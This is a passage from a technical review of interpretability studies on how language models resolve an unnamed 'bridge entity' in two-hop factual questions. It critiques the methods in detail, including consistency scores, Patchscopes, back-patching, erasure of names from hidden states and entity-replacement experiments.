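For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the two-hop prompt with "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model uses the bridge entity, stronger recall of Stevie Wonder should make its predictions for the two prompts more alike. They measured this with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions are more similar. Suppose "Lula" and "Mary" are the only possible answers, and the one-hop prompt gives them 80% and 20%. If the two-hop prompt gives 50% each, the consistency is −0.80. If it gives 70% and 30%, the consistency rises to −0.58. The score doesn't depend on whether "Lula" is correct, so it also works for facts the model gets wrong.

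They then moved the hidden state at the description token slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, and checked whether consistency rose:

new state = h + α × (gradient of the recall score)

At α = 0, the rate of change in consistency is the dot product of the gradients of the two scores. It is positive when the change that strengthens recall also makes the two predictions more alike. In a model with random weights, it was positive about half the time, which confirms the chance level of 0.5.

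In the trained models it happened in 61–65% of cases, and the rate did not improve from 7B to 70B parameters. The test intervenes on the hidden state but considers only an infinitesimal step, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A positive result could therefore correspond to a negligible change in the answer.

### Why a frequency above 0.5 is weak evidence for a single prompt

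A frequency of 0.71 can be strong evidence about thousands of prompts but weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose the description reliably raises the recall score for a share q of prompts, and the score is equally likely to rise or fall for the rest. The expected frequency is then q + (1 − q)/2. A frequency of 0.71 implies that q is 0.42, so the score would rise by chance in another 29% of prompts. If the score rises on a particular prompt, the probability that the rise is not due to chance is therefore 0.42 / 0.71, or 59%. For the second hop in the 7B model, the same calculation gives 44%.

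Yang and colleagues also counted how often both tests succeeded on the same prompt. In the 7B model, the highest frequency was 0.46 with entity substitution and 0.38 with relation substitution, compared with 0.25 if each test were a coin toss. But if the tests succeeded independently at the rates in the table, both would succeed with frequencies of about 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45 and 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40, respectively. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but it suggests that the joint results add little to the separate ones.

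The strongest evidence is again for particular types of question. Yang and colleagues report that up to 23% of types use the two-hop route in more than 80% of cases, where the 80% applies to each hop separately. Their threshold for both hops together was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed this combined threshold with entity substitution and 9 with relation substitution.

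### Reading the bridge entity with Patchscopes

Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 two-hop questions and, for each model, removed the 10–14% that the model could guess from a shortened prompt. This filter doesn't remove questions for which the model has memorized the answer to the full description.

They then compared two groups of questions for each of six models. In the correct group, the model correctly answered both the full question and its first hop. In the incorrect group, it correctly answered each hop separately but failed the full question. Each group contained 172 to 656 questions, sampled to balance the types of bridge entity.

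Across all models and both groups, they decoded the bridge entity from the description token in 41–78% of cases. The table gives the results for three models, with the average layer at which each entity first became readable:

| Model and group | Bridge entity at description token | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
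| Llama 3 8B, incorrect | 46%, layer 11.9 | 25%, layer 15.3 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, correct | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, incorrect | 57%, layer 29.2 | 46%, layer 34.5 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B, correct | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B, incorrect | 78%, layer 4.9 | 67%, layer 9.2 | 65%, layer 13.6 |

On average, the bridge entity becomes readable at the description token several layers before the answer does at the last token. Biran and colleagues concluded that the lower layers resolve the first hop and the upper layers then use the result for the second.

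The decoding rates are hard to interpret by themselves. Even on questions that the models answered correctly, Patchscopes missed the answer at the last token in 14–29% of cases, so a failure to decode the bridge entity doesn't show that it is absent. The method also found the right answer in 33–65% of cases where the model gave a wrong one. Those hits may be chance matches, or they may reflect information that the model didn't use. Running the same test for an unrelated entity of the same type would help separate the two.

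The layer numbers are also uncertain, because the layers that run after a Patchscopes insertion might complete the first hop themselves. The bridge entity may then become readable at an earlier layer than the one where the model resolves it in the original run.

Later work mostly supports the order Biran and colleagues found, in which the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer on average. On questions from MQuAKE, Liu and colleagues could first read the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the named subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the last token of the prompt. When they strictly filtered out noisy readings, these averages rose to 6.3 and 12.2. In 37% of individual two-hop questions, however, the answer became readable first. The bridge entity's layer also differs from the 8.9 in the table for the same model, so it is not a fixed property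 of the model.

Transformers trained on invented facts show a clearer sequence. Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence of the bridge entity at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the answer's probability at the second relation's token rose only after that. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) located the bridge entity at the same position in the middle layers by copying states between questions and counting only cases where the model gave the exact answer that the copied entity implied. With chains of up to four facts, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models look up one bridge entity after another in successive layers. These models learned from many examples of the task, so the results show that a transformer can work this way, but not that models trained on ordinary text usually do.

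### How information reaches the last token

Biran and colleagues tested whether the last token depends on the description token by blocking attention between the two in windows of seven layers. If the model stopped giving the right answer, they concluded that critical information had passed between the tokens in those layers.

They combined this test with two others. One checked whether the bridge entity was the top-scoring word for a vector that an attention or MLP layer added at the last token. The other used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity there. At least one of the three methods gave a positive result for 78–97% of correctly answered questions, usually in the middle layers. These percentages don't measure how often blocking alone changed the answer. When blocking does change the answer, the missing information could be the song, Lennon or Yoko Ono.

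In five of the six models, the first positive result came earlier for incorrectly answered questions than for correctly answered ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that information may leave the description token before the model has resolved the first hop. But for the incorrectly answered questions, they counted any change in the generated text as a positive result, because the model's original answer was already wrong. This looser standard alone could produce earlier positive results.

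Finding the bridge entity at the last token also doesn't show that the model uses it there. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Replacing the whole hidden state at the city's last token changed the answer in 85% of 1,038 pairs. At the prompt's last token, a trained classifier identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole hidden state there had no effect. Zahedi and colleagues found a similar contrast with Dallas and Texas. So one of Biran and colleagues' three signs of transfer can appear where the answer doesn't depend on it.

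Other researchers have looked for the attention heads that carry the bridge entity. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern", from which it had to infer that the task was to name the capital of the city's country. The researchers copied head outputs into these prompts from prompts about telephone codes, such as one where the unnamed country was Canada. The answer to that prompt is a number, so the copied outputs could not simply contain the name of Canada's capital. A very small set of heads was responsible for identifying the country.

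*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) searched in five languages for heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge entity, but not when the prompt supplies it. When the researchers applied Patchscopes to a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the model produced "Australia". However, they read the hidden state of the head's whole layer, and that state also includes information from other components.

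When the six models tested by Biran and colleagues answered correctly, MLP layers promoted the predicted word at the last token more often than attention layers did. In Llama 2 13B, that word was the top-scoring output of an MLP layer in 68.5% of cases, compared with 28.8% for attention. Geva and colleagues had found nearly the reverse for single facts. The larger role of MLP layers in multi-hop questions would fit a second lookup in the upper MLP layers, but the two studies used different models, so the number of hops may not explain the difference.

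### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues proposed that models fail some two-hop questions because they resolve the first hop too late. If the bridge entity appears only in upper layers, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second hop. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average in the incorrect group, though the largest difference in a 32-layer model was only three layers.

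They tested the idea with back-patching, which puts a later hidden state into an earlier layer:

1. Run the question and record the hidden state at one token, for example after layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, and replace the hidden state at the same token after layer 8 with the recorded one.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

The recorded state passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. If it already represents Lennon, those layers may add facts about him on this pass.

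For each model and token, back-patching between some pair of layers repaired 32–66% of the wrong answers. The rate was highest at the description token in Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3 8B, it was 39% at the description token and 47% at the last token. At the last token, repairs were most common when the state was copied from an upper layer into a low one, as the hypothesis predicts.

But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and that pair could differ between questions. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39% of questions. The accidental rate could be much lower because neighboring pairs tend to give similar results, so the attempts are not independent. It could also be higher when the answer is a well-known country, which a disturbed model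 might produce more than 0.1% of the time.

The 66% therefore shows that a successful back-patch exists for many questions, but it doesn't show that a researcher could repair 66% of errors without knowing the answers. It is also limited evidence for the proposed cause. The right answer was already readable at the last token for many of these questions, so back-patching might strengthen that answer without a new lookup. Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that back-patching compensates for weak recall of the answer in the lower layers. Every question originally answered correctly also had at least one pair that left the answer correct, but other pairs may still have made it wrong.

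A stronger test would choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and measure how often the patch succeeds on another. It would also insert a state from a different question at the same place, to see how often an arbitrary disturbance produces the right answer. Finally, it would count the correct answers that the patch makes wrong.

Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, added the first two of these controls. Serval tested SmolLM3-3B, a small model, on weekday questions. It answered 96% of one-step questions correctly but only 36% of two-step ones. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers at the last token and retested the best two. The table shows how much more accurate the model was, in percentage points, with its own later state than with one from a question with a different answer.

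| Questions | Layer 16 into layer 13 | Layer 19 into layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions used to select the pairs | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where the second hop happens, because the better pair changed between runs. However, the pair 16 and 13 beat its control every time, so back-patching may have a small real effect there. The test included questions that the model already answered correctly, and counting days is different from recalling facts about people, so the result doesn't give a corrected figure to replace the 66%.

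### Stopping at the bridge entity

A model can also fail by giving the bridge entity as its answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied this in Llama 2 7B with prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. They compared how the model ranked three names for each of 568 questions about people. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the named person's own relation (Mozart's spouse, Constanze) in 5.3%. Shi reports a similar error in models with edited facts, where the bridge entity made up 25–56% of the wrong answers from two editing methods.

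The word order helps to explain this. "Mother" comes before "spouse", so its hidden state is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the upper layers build up the prediction "Maria". In the failed cases, the last token receives this information at around layer 28, and the model's final layer is 31. The remaining layers can still use Maria, the bridge entity, to retrieve Leopold, but this raises Leopold's logit less than the direct signal raises Maria's. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only in part that the first hop comes too late, since the upper layers do have some of the knowledge needed for the second hop.

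Their remedy, back attention, lets lower layers attend to hidden states from higher layers at other positions. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer trained with it matched a two-layer one, and adding it to four pretrained models improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets. Unlike back-patching, it doesn't require choosing the layers for each question after seeing the answer. The gains show that further processing of later states helps, but extra processing could help even if a late first hop didn't cause the errors.

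## What happens when the unnamed subject is erased?

A bridge entity has no tokens in the prompt to damage, but the model may still represent it in its hidden states. Researchers can leave the prompt intact, remove the bridge entity's name from one hidden state, and check whether the answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this at the last token of two-hop prompts in GPT-J. In their question about the capital of Pablo Picasso's country, the bridge entity is Spain and the answer is Madrid.

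### When the two names become readable

They first applied the logit lens to the last token in each of GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The prompts came from MQuAKE, and the model could complete them correctly without worked examples. For each name, they rescaled the probability p so that it ran from 0 in the lowest-scoring layer to 1 in the highest:

rescaled probability = (p − lowest p) / (highest p − lowest p)

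On average, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15–17 and the answer in layers 21–24. With single-hop prompts such as "The capital of Spain is", the subject had no clear peak before the answer began to rise.

The rescaling shows when a name is most readable but not how readable it is. A name whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.01% gets the same peak as one that rises to 50%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, had already found the same order in Llama 2 7B, with the entity peaking before the answer. But in that model the order also held when the prompt named the entity, so the contrast between single-hop and two-hop prompts may be specific to GPT-J.

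### Removing a name from a hidden state

A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state h and that token's vector w in the output vocabulary matrix W. To erase "Spain", Zhang and colleagues write down a target list of logits, s*. In this list, "Spain" has the lowest logit in the vocabulary and every other token keeps the logit it had. They then look for the change in h that comes closest to the target:

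Δ = the change that minimizes ‖W(h + Δ) − s*‖²

An exact match is generally impossible. Llama 2 7B, one of the models on which Li and colleagues first used this method, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden states of only 4,096 numbers. No change to so few numbers can lower one logit and leave the other 31,999 alone. For a name of one token, the best compromise is:

Δ = −c (WᵀW)⁻¹w

Here c is the gap between the name's logit and the lowest logit. This change lowers the name's logit by c × wᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹w, which is usually much less than c. Summed over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the factors wᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹w equal the number of entries in the hidden state, 4,096, so their average is 12.8%. For an average token, a requested drop of 10 would become 1.28. Country names may be far from average, but an exact least-squares solution could leave much of the name unerased.

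In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give a different approximation, which moves h directly against w until the name reaches the lowest logit. This achieves the full drop but also changes the logit of every token whose vector overlaps with w, which may include the answer. To compensate, they add a multiple of the answer's vector, chosen so that the logit lens gives the answer the same probability as before.

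An example with two-dimensional hidden states shows the trade-off. Suppose the vector for "Spain" is (1, 0), the vector for "Madrid" is (0.6, 0.8), and the lowest logit in the vocabulary is 0. For simplicity, the compensation here restores the answer's logit instead of its probability.

| Step | Hidden state | Logit of "Spain" | Logit of "Madrid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 |
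| Erase "Spain" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Compensate for the loss to "Madrid" | (1.08, 2.44) | 1.08 | 2.6 |

Without compensation, "Madrid" loses 1.8 logits before any later layer runs. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so this loss would carry through to the output even if no later layer used "Spain". With compensation, a fall in the final probability must come from how later layers respond to the change. However, compensation also restores about a third of "Spain".

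### How much does the answer depend on the erased name?

When erasing from whole hidden states, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the answer's output probability fell. The drop was clearest in layers 17–19, where it was at most about 2.5 percentage points. Erasing an unrelated token had no significant effect in any layer. This is evidence that the intact run depends on something at the last token that points toward the bridge entity's name. The drop is hard to judge without the answer's original probability, since 2.5 points would be half of a 5% probability but only a tenth of a 25% one.

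The unrelated token is a weak control. Its logit is probably low already, so erasing it takes a smaller change to the hidden state, and its vector probably overlaps less with the answer's vector. A stricter control would erase another country, such as France, with a change of the same length. If that lowered the probability of "Madrid" just as much, the model would seem to depend on information about countries in general, or simply on the hidden state being undisturbed.

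The method can also miss a bridge entity that the model uses. It removes only what the output matrix can decode, and Belrose and colleagues showed that middle layers can encode information in other formats. The model may therefore still use the bridge entity below layer 17, even though the erasure had no clear effect there.

Like any corruption test, erasure can show only that the model's answer depends on what was erased, not that replacing Spain with another country would produce that country's capital.

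Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on single-hop prompts, erasing the named subject at the last token. They found no significant effect except at the input layer. Their plot's scale ends at 0.03 percentage points, about one-eightieth of the largest two-hop effect. The comparison is not exact, because the plot's caption describes changing the MLP layer's input instead of the whole hidden state.

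The exception at the input layer is a reason for caution about the method. GPT-J runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so the input to its first MLP layer comes only from the prompt's final token. That input can't contain information about the subject, so any drop there must come from the disturbance itself.

The lack of effect in the other layers fits the usual account of single-hop recall, in which the last token gets a property from the subject's position and doesn't need to contain the subject's name. But this result is about what the last token contains, so it doesn't show which MLP layers supply the fact.

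### Does the answer come from deeper MLP layers?

Zhang and colleagues erased the bridge entity from the output of one MLP layer at a time to find out which component turns that entity into the answer. They found a positive effect in layers 17–21 and concluded that models retrieve the second fact of a two-hop question from deeper MLP layers, whereas they rely on shallow ones for single-hop questions. They based an editing method on this conclusion.

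The measurement does not support the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues changed the way they calculate the effect for this experiment. If m is the output of the MLP layer, the formula is:

effect = P(answer read from m) − P(answer read from the altered m)

The test applies the output matrix to the same vector that it has just altered. No part of the model runs between the change and the measurement, so the test can't show whether a layer depends on "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid".

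What it measures depends on whether they compensated for the loss to the answer. If they didn't, the answer can become less likely just because the two names have overlapping vectors, as in the second row of the table. If they did, they would have held the answer's probability constant exactly where they measured it, leaving only approximation error. The largest reported effect is about 7 in a million, which is small enough to fit either explanation.

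The peak in layers 17–21 may mean that MLP outputs there point toward both names. This would happen whether the layers retrieved the answer or strengthened names that were already present. A direct test would be to erase the bridge entity from an MLP layer's input and check whether the layer's output still favored the answer.

### The earlier experiment in Llama 2

Li and colleagues developed the erasure method on Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, using 1,000 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. In both models, erasing the bridge entity at the last token in layers 15–20 lowered the answer's probability. Erasing the same number of random tokens had almost no effect. If the erasure also lowered the answer's logits at the altered layer, they restored those logits.

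The published results don't show the absolute size of the effects. For each question, negative effects were set to zero and the results were rescaled across layers to run from 0 to 1, before averaging over questions. A question with a largest drop of 0.01 percentage points therefore counts as much as one with a largest drop of 30. Setting negative effects to zero can also turn noise into a positive average. For example, effects of +2 and −2 points average to 0, but they average to +1 once the −2 is set to zero.

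In a second experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the components responsible. They took two-hop questions that the model got wrong even though it knew both facts, and paired each with a prompt for the second fact alone. For example, they paired "The nationality of the author of *Misery* is" with "The nationality of Stephen King is". They then copied attention or MLP outputs from the single-hop run into the two-hop run. Copying attention outputs at the last token, around layers 18 and 19, helped the right answer most.

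These layers lie within the range found by erasure, and Li and colleagues infer that attention there helps generate and use the bridge entity. However, the copied output may already have contained the answer. When a prompt names Stephen King, attention can extract "United States" from the position of his name and bring it to the last token, as Geva and colleagues found for many single-hop prompts. Copying that output would repair the answer without a second lookup.

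Li and colleagues also examined how the model fails, in a sample of 200 questions, and used the logit lens on an example of each kind of error:

| Error | Share | Example | Logit lens reading of the bridge entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the bridge entity as the answer | 36% | "France" for the head of state of the artist ORLAN's country | France appears in the middle layers, but weakly |
| Loses the bridge entity | 15% | "United Kingdom" or "Italy" for the nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | Donna Summer never appears |
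| Gives something related to the bridge entity | 14% | "Los Angeles" or "New York" for the capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | The United States appears only in the last layer |

In another 12%, the model seemed to answer directly from the named subject. One example per category can't establish a cause, but the first row matches the most common error Yu and colleagues later found in the same model.

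### Following the answer through individual neurons

Yu and colleagues approached the same question without erasing anything. They divided each layer's output into contributions from neurons. A neuron in an MLP layer contributes one column of the layer's second matrix, multiplied by the neuron's activity, and they define attention neurons in a similar way. They score a late neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the model's prediction when they add it to the state entering its layer:

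importance = log P(prediction | state + neuron) − log P(prediction | state)

If a neuron doubles the probability of "Maria" from 1% to 2%, its importance is log 2, or about 0.69. Earlier neurons seldom raise the answer's probability directly, but they can activate later neurons that do. Yu and colleagues therefore took the 300 most important attention neurons and calculated how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them.

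They applied this method to 889 single-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B and describe four stages:

1. MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information about him.
2. Attention neurons at the same position extract his general features.
3. MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last token process those features further.
4. Attention and MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last token produce "Maria".

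The knowledge behind the first two stages lies mainly in layers 7–20, and the knowledge that links Mozart's features and "mother" to Maria lies in layers 20–31. This order follows partly from the wording, because the hidden state at "Mozart" can't depend on whether "mother" or "father" comes next. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the logit difference between Maria and Leopold, Mozart's father, stayed small at the first person's name in every layer but rose sharply at the relation and the last token from about layer 19 or 20.

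Although these prompts are single-hop, they depend on neurons in the upper layers, including MLP neurons. This is evidence against a simple division in which single-hop questions use shallow MLP layers and two-hop questions use deep ones. Word order may explain part of the disagreement. In "The capital of Spain is", the relation comes before the subject, so the model could select the capital at "Spain".

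In two-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the description token is "mother" and the bridge entity is Maria. Yu and colleagues compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it answered with the bridge entity. The table shows the description token's share of total importance, measured separately by neuron scores and by patching.

| Model | Neuron scores, correct | Neuron scores, wrong | Patching, correct | Patching, wrong |
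|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Not given | Not given | 1.66% | 5.43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38% | 32.18% | 4.98% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.50% | 40.36% | 11.23% | 21.52% |

The upper layers at the description token matter more when the model stops at the bridge entity. This complicates the erasure experiments, because if "Maria" reaches the last token late and competes with "Leopold", erasing her name there could make the right answer more likely. Zhang et al. and Li et al. both set negative effects to zero in their plots, which would hide any layer where this happened.

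### Where the accounts agree

| Study | Model | Information about the entity | Answer | Component emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Erasure matters in layers 15–20 | Readable after the bridge entity | Attention, layers 18–19 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 layers | Readable in layers 15–17, erasure matters in 17–19 | Readable in layers 21–24 | MLP, layers 17–21 |
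| Yu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Entity features in layers 7–20 | Relation-specific knowledge in layers 20–31 | Both |

All three accounts place information about the entity in the middle layers and the production of the answer in higher layers, and they give the last token a central role. They differ on which components are involved. *ACE*, a later neuron-level study, describes the unnamed subject as activating a sequence of neurons across layers that together accumulate information toward the answer. This description doesn't require one dividing line between layers.

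The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations, because all three studies use the output vocabulary matrix to identify names inside the model. Patching whole states avoids this dependence, and its results at the last token are less favorable. In Merin's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, replacing the entire hidden state there did not change the answer. The small effect of erasure in GPT-J may therefore not carry over to other models and prompts.

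## What happens when the unnamed subject is replaced?

Erasing Spain from a hidden state can make "Madrid" less likely, but so can many other kinds of damage. Replacing the bridge entity allows a more specific prediction. If a researcher replaces the model's representation of John Lennon with one of Beyoncé in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the answer should change to Jay-Z, which general damage is unlikely to produce. Researchers can also use replacement when a model fails to identify the bridge entity, supplying the correct one and checking whether the model then recalls the second fact.

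### Adding the missing name

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, tried such a repair on GPT-2. One of their prompts was "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", and the missing name was "The Great Barrier Reef". They took the vectors for the name's tokens from the output vocabulary matrix, added them up, and put the sum into one attention layer:

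new attention output = attention output + τ × (sum of the name's token vectors)

The number τ sets the strength of the injection. In GPT-2 small, injecting at layer 9 with τ = 4 raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

They tried injections at every layer with strengths from 1 to 15, on 106 handwritten prompts and 1,000 prompts generated from templates. The table shows the answer's average probability without injection, then the average percentage change at the best layer and strength. For the control, they injected common words such as nouns and verbs.

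| Model and prompts | Prompt names the entity | Prompt describes the entity | Change with the right name | Change with common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, handwritten | 15.7% | 8.7% | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| GPT-2 large, handwritten | 28.0% | 15.7% | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 small, templates | 0.07% | 0.09% | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
| GPT-2 large, templates | 0.23% | 0.20% | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

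The largest gain, 424%, is the least informative because it raises the answer's probability from 0.09% to a value still below 0.5%. GPT-2 small also did no better on the template prompts when they named the entity, so failing to identify the entity can't have been its main problem there. On the handwritten prompts, naming the entity nearly doubled the answer's probability, so the smaller gains from injection are better evidence that it repaired a failure to identify the entity.

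The results with common words show that not every addition helps. However, the vectors for "Barrier" and "Reef" may overlap with the vector for "Australia", as "Spain" and "Madrid" do in the erasure example. The injection could then raise the answer's logit directly, without a second lookup. A stricter control would inject the Belize Barrier Reef and check whether the model answers "Belize". *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) extended the method to GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and GPT-J and compared other ways of turning a name into a vector.

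### Inserting the entity as the model represents it

An output vector makes a model more likely to produce a word, but the middle layers may represent a country or a person in another format. Shi therefore took the replacement from the model's own hidden states. Applied to the question about Pablo Picasso's country, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the sentence "This is about Spain" and record the hidden state at "Spain" after a chosen layer.
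2. Run "The capital of the country of citizenship of Pablo Picasso is".
3. At the description token, here the end of "Picasso", replace the hidden state after the same layer with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue and check whether it answers "Madrid".
5. Repeat this for every layer.

Shi used 200 questions for each of two Qwen models and 120 for Llama 3, without checking whether the models knew the second fact. The models' accuracy when the prompt names the entity is therefore a rough upper limit.

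| Model | Description only | Entity inserted at the best layer | Entity named in the prompt | Layers where insertion works well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

Insertion reaches about 60–90% of the accuracy that naming the entity gives. It achieves 50% of the improvement that naming gives over the description for Qwen2.5, 77% for Llama 3 and 89% for Qwen3. Part of the shortfall may come from the other tokens, which still describe Picasso.

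Above these layers, accuracy falls back toward its level with the description alone, probably because later tokens have already received information from the description token. Missed processing does not explain the drop, since the inserted state comes from the same layer as the state it replaces.

The result is clearer for a relation that could not have appeared in the model's original training data. Shi trained Qwen3-4B on an invented relation, "holiday destination". Inserting the destination at layers 8–16 then raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 10% to 80%, but when it was inserted at layer 24 or later, accuracy reached at most 17%.

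These experiments show that the models can apply the second relation to an entity inserted at the description token, but not that they normally represent the entity there on their own. Accuracy in the main test was only 3–6% before the insertion, so that test mostly covers questions the models got wrong without it.

### How long do later tokens use the description?

Using questions that the models answered correctly, Shi tested at which layer later tokens no longer depend on the description token. Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to it from a chosen layer to the top of the model. Biran and colleagues had blocked attention in windows of seven layers. Blocking attention through to the top layer shows by which layer the transfer of information from the description token to later tokens is complete.

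| Model | Questions | Answers that survive a cut from a given layer | Answers that survive a cut two layers higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 277 | 86% from layer 22 | 99% from layer 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 246 | 84% from layer 16 | 95% from layer 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 242 | 81% from layer 24 | 93% from layer 26 |

Shi defines the end of the transfer as the first layer where a cut can begin and still leave at least 90% of the answers intact. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is layer 24 of 28, many layers after insertion stops working well.

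The two results are compatible if information about the bridge entity moves to later tokens gradually, over many layers. By layer 15, those tokens have already received some of it, so inserting a different entity there is too late to replace that part. A cut at the same layer still removes needed information that hasn't reached them yet.

Even cuts to this connection that began in the early layers removed only 40–48% of the correct answers. On the other questions, the model may have used other tokens of the description, such as the earlier part of a person's name, or a route that bypasses the bridge entity. The estimated end of the transfer has little bearing on those questions.

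### Replacing the entity after an edit

Shi also replaced bridge entities in models that had learned a changed fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on the statement that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, Qwen2.5-7B completed "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is" with "Latvia", stopping at the bridge entity instead of naming a language.

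For 213 questions of this kind, Shi took the new entity's state from the unedited model and inserted it at the end of the description, changing nothing else. Accuracy in the fine-tuned models rose from 21–28% to 54–55% for Qwen2.5, and reached 35–45% for Llama 3 and 45–51% for Qwen3. Inserting the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depends on which entity the state represents.

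The reverse replacement worked too. In models that Shi had trained to represent the new entity at this position, putting the old entity back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

Changing one hidden state to insert the new entity was enough to override what the unedited models knew about the person, even though they had never learned the changed facts. With the insertion, they gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 68% of cases for Qwen2.5, 57% for Llama 3 and 58% for Qwen3. Without it, they answered 51%, 43% and 45% of questions correctly from their original facts.

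Two details of the scoring weaken this evidence a little. The old and unrelated entities didn't produce the new answer, but the published accuracy doesn't show whether they produced the answers that would follow from them. An answer also counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in ten generated tokens, so a continuation that named Latvia and then its language would pass. Under a stricter rule that excludes such continuations, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the original facts, scored over two forms of each question, falls from 54% to 35%. Shi doesn't report scores under this rule for the replacements.

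### Different entities, and the same entity by another route

A state copied from another question may carry more than the entity. Suppose a model has memorized whole two-hop questions and uses the state above "Imagine" as a code for the stored answer. Copying in the state from another song could then change the answer without the model looking up a spouse.

Massoli and colleagues addressed this by taking the replacement state from two kinds of question, called donors. One kind leads to a different bridge entity, and the other leads to the same entity through a different starting point and different relations. In the running example, "Julia Lennon's son" would be a same-entity donor for "Imagine's performer". Both kinds of donor have the same remaining relations as the original question.

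Their ten-hop model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers six times, has 200 entities, and a trained classifier supplies one direction for each. Together these directions span 199 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. The researchers changed only that part:

new state = old state + P(donor state − old state)

P keeps the part of the difference that lies within the 199 dimensions.

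When the replacement came from a different entity (the donor), the model usually gave the donor's answer, far more often than it did after random changes of the same size. The replacement also affected later entities in the chain. When it was made at passes two to four, the donor's next two entities became readable after one more pass in 81–98% of cases and the third in 31–71%, while the fourth was essentially unaffected.

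With same-entity donors, the model still gave its original answer in 99.57–99.87% of cases, and in at least 98.33% even when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state.

Each test leaves open a possibility that the other excludes:

| What the model uses at this position | Result with a different-entity donor | Result with a same-entity donor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original answer stays | Original answer stays |
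| A code specific to one memorized question | Donor's answer appears | Original answer is usually lost |
| The entity, in a form shared across questions | Donor's answer appears | Original answer stays |

Only the last row matches both results, but two explanations not in the table would also match them. First, the donor and original question share all the remaining relations, so the replaced part might already contain the final answer. This is unlikely, since replacements in the first four passes produced the donor's answer before the fifth pass in at most 0.4% of cases. Second, the replaced part might hold an unresolved description from which later passes could still identify the entity. Massoli and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing positions where their classifier could already identify the entity, although the model may not use the information that the classifier reads.

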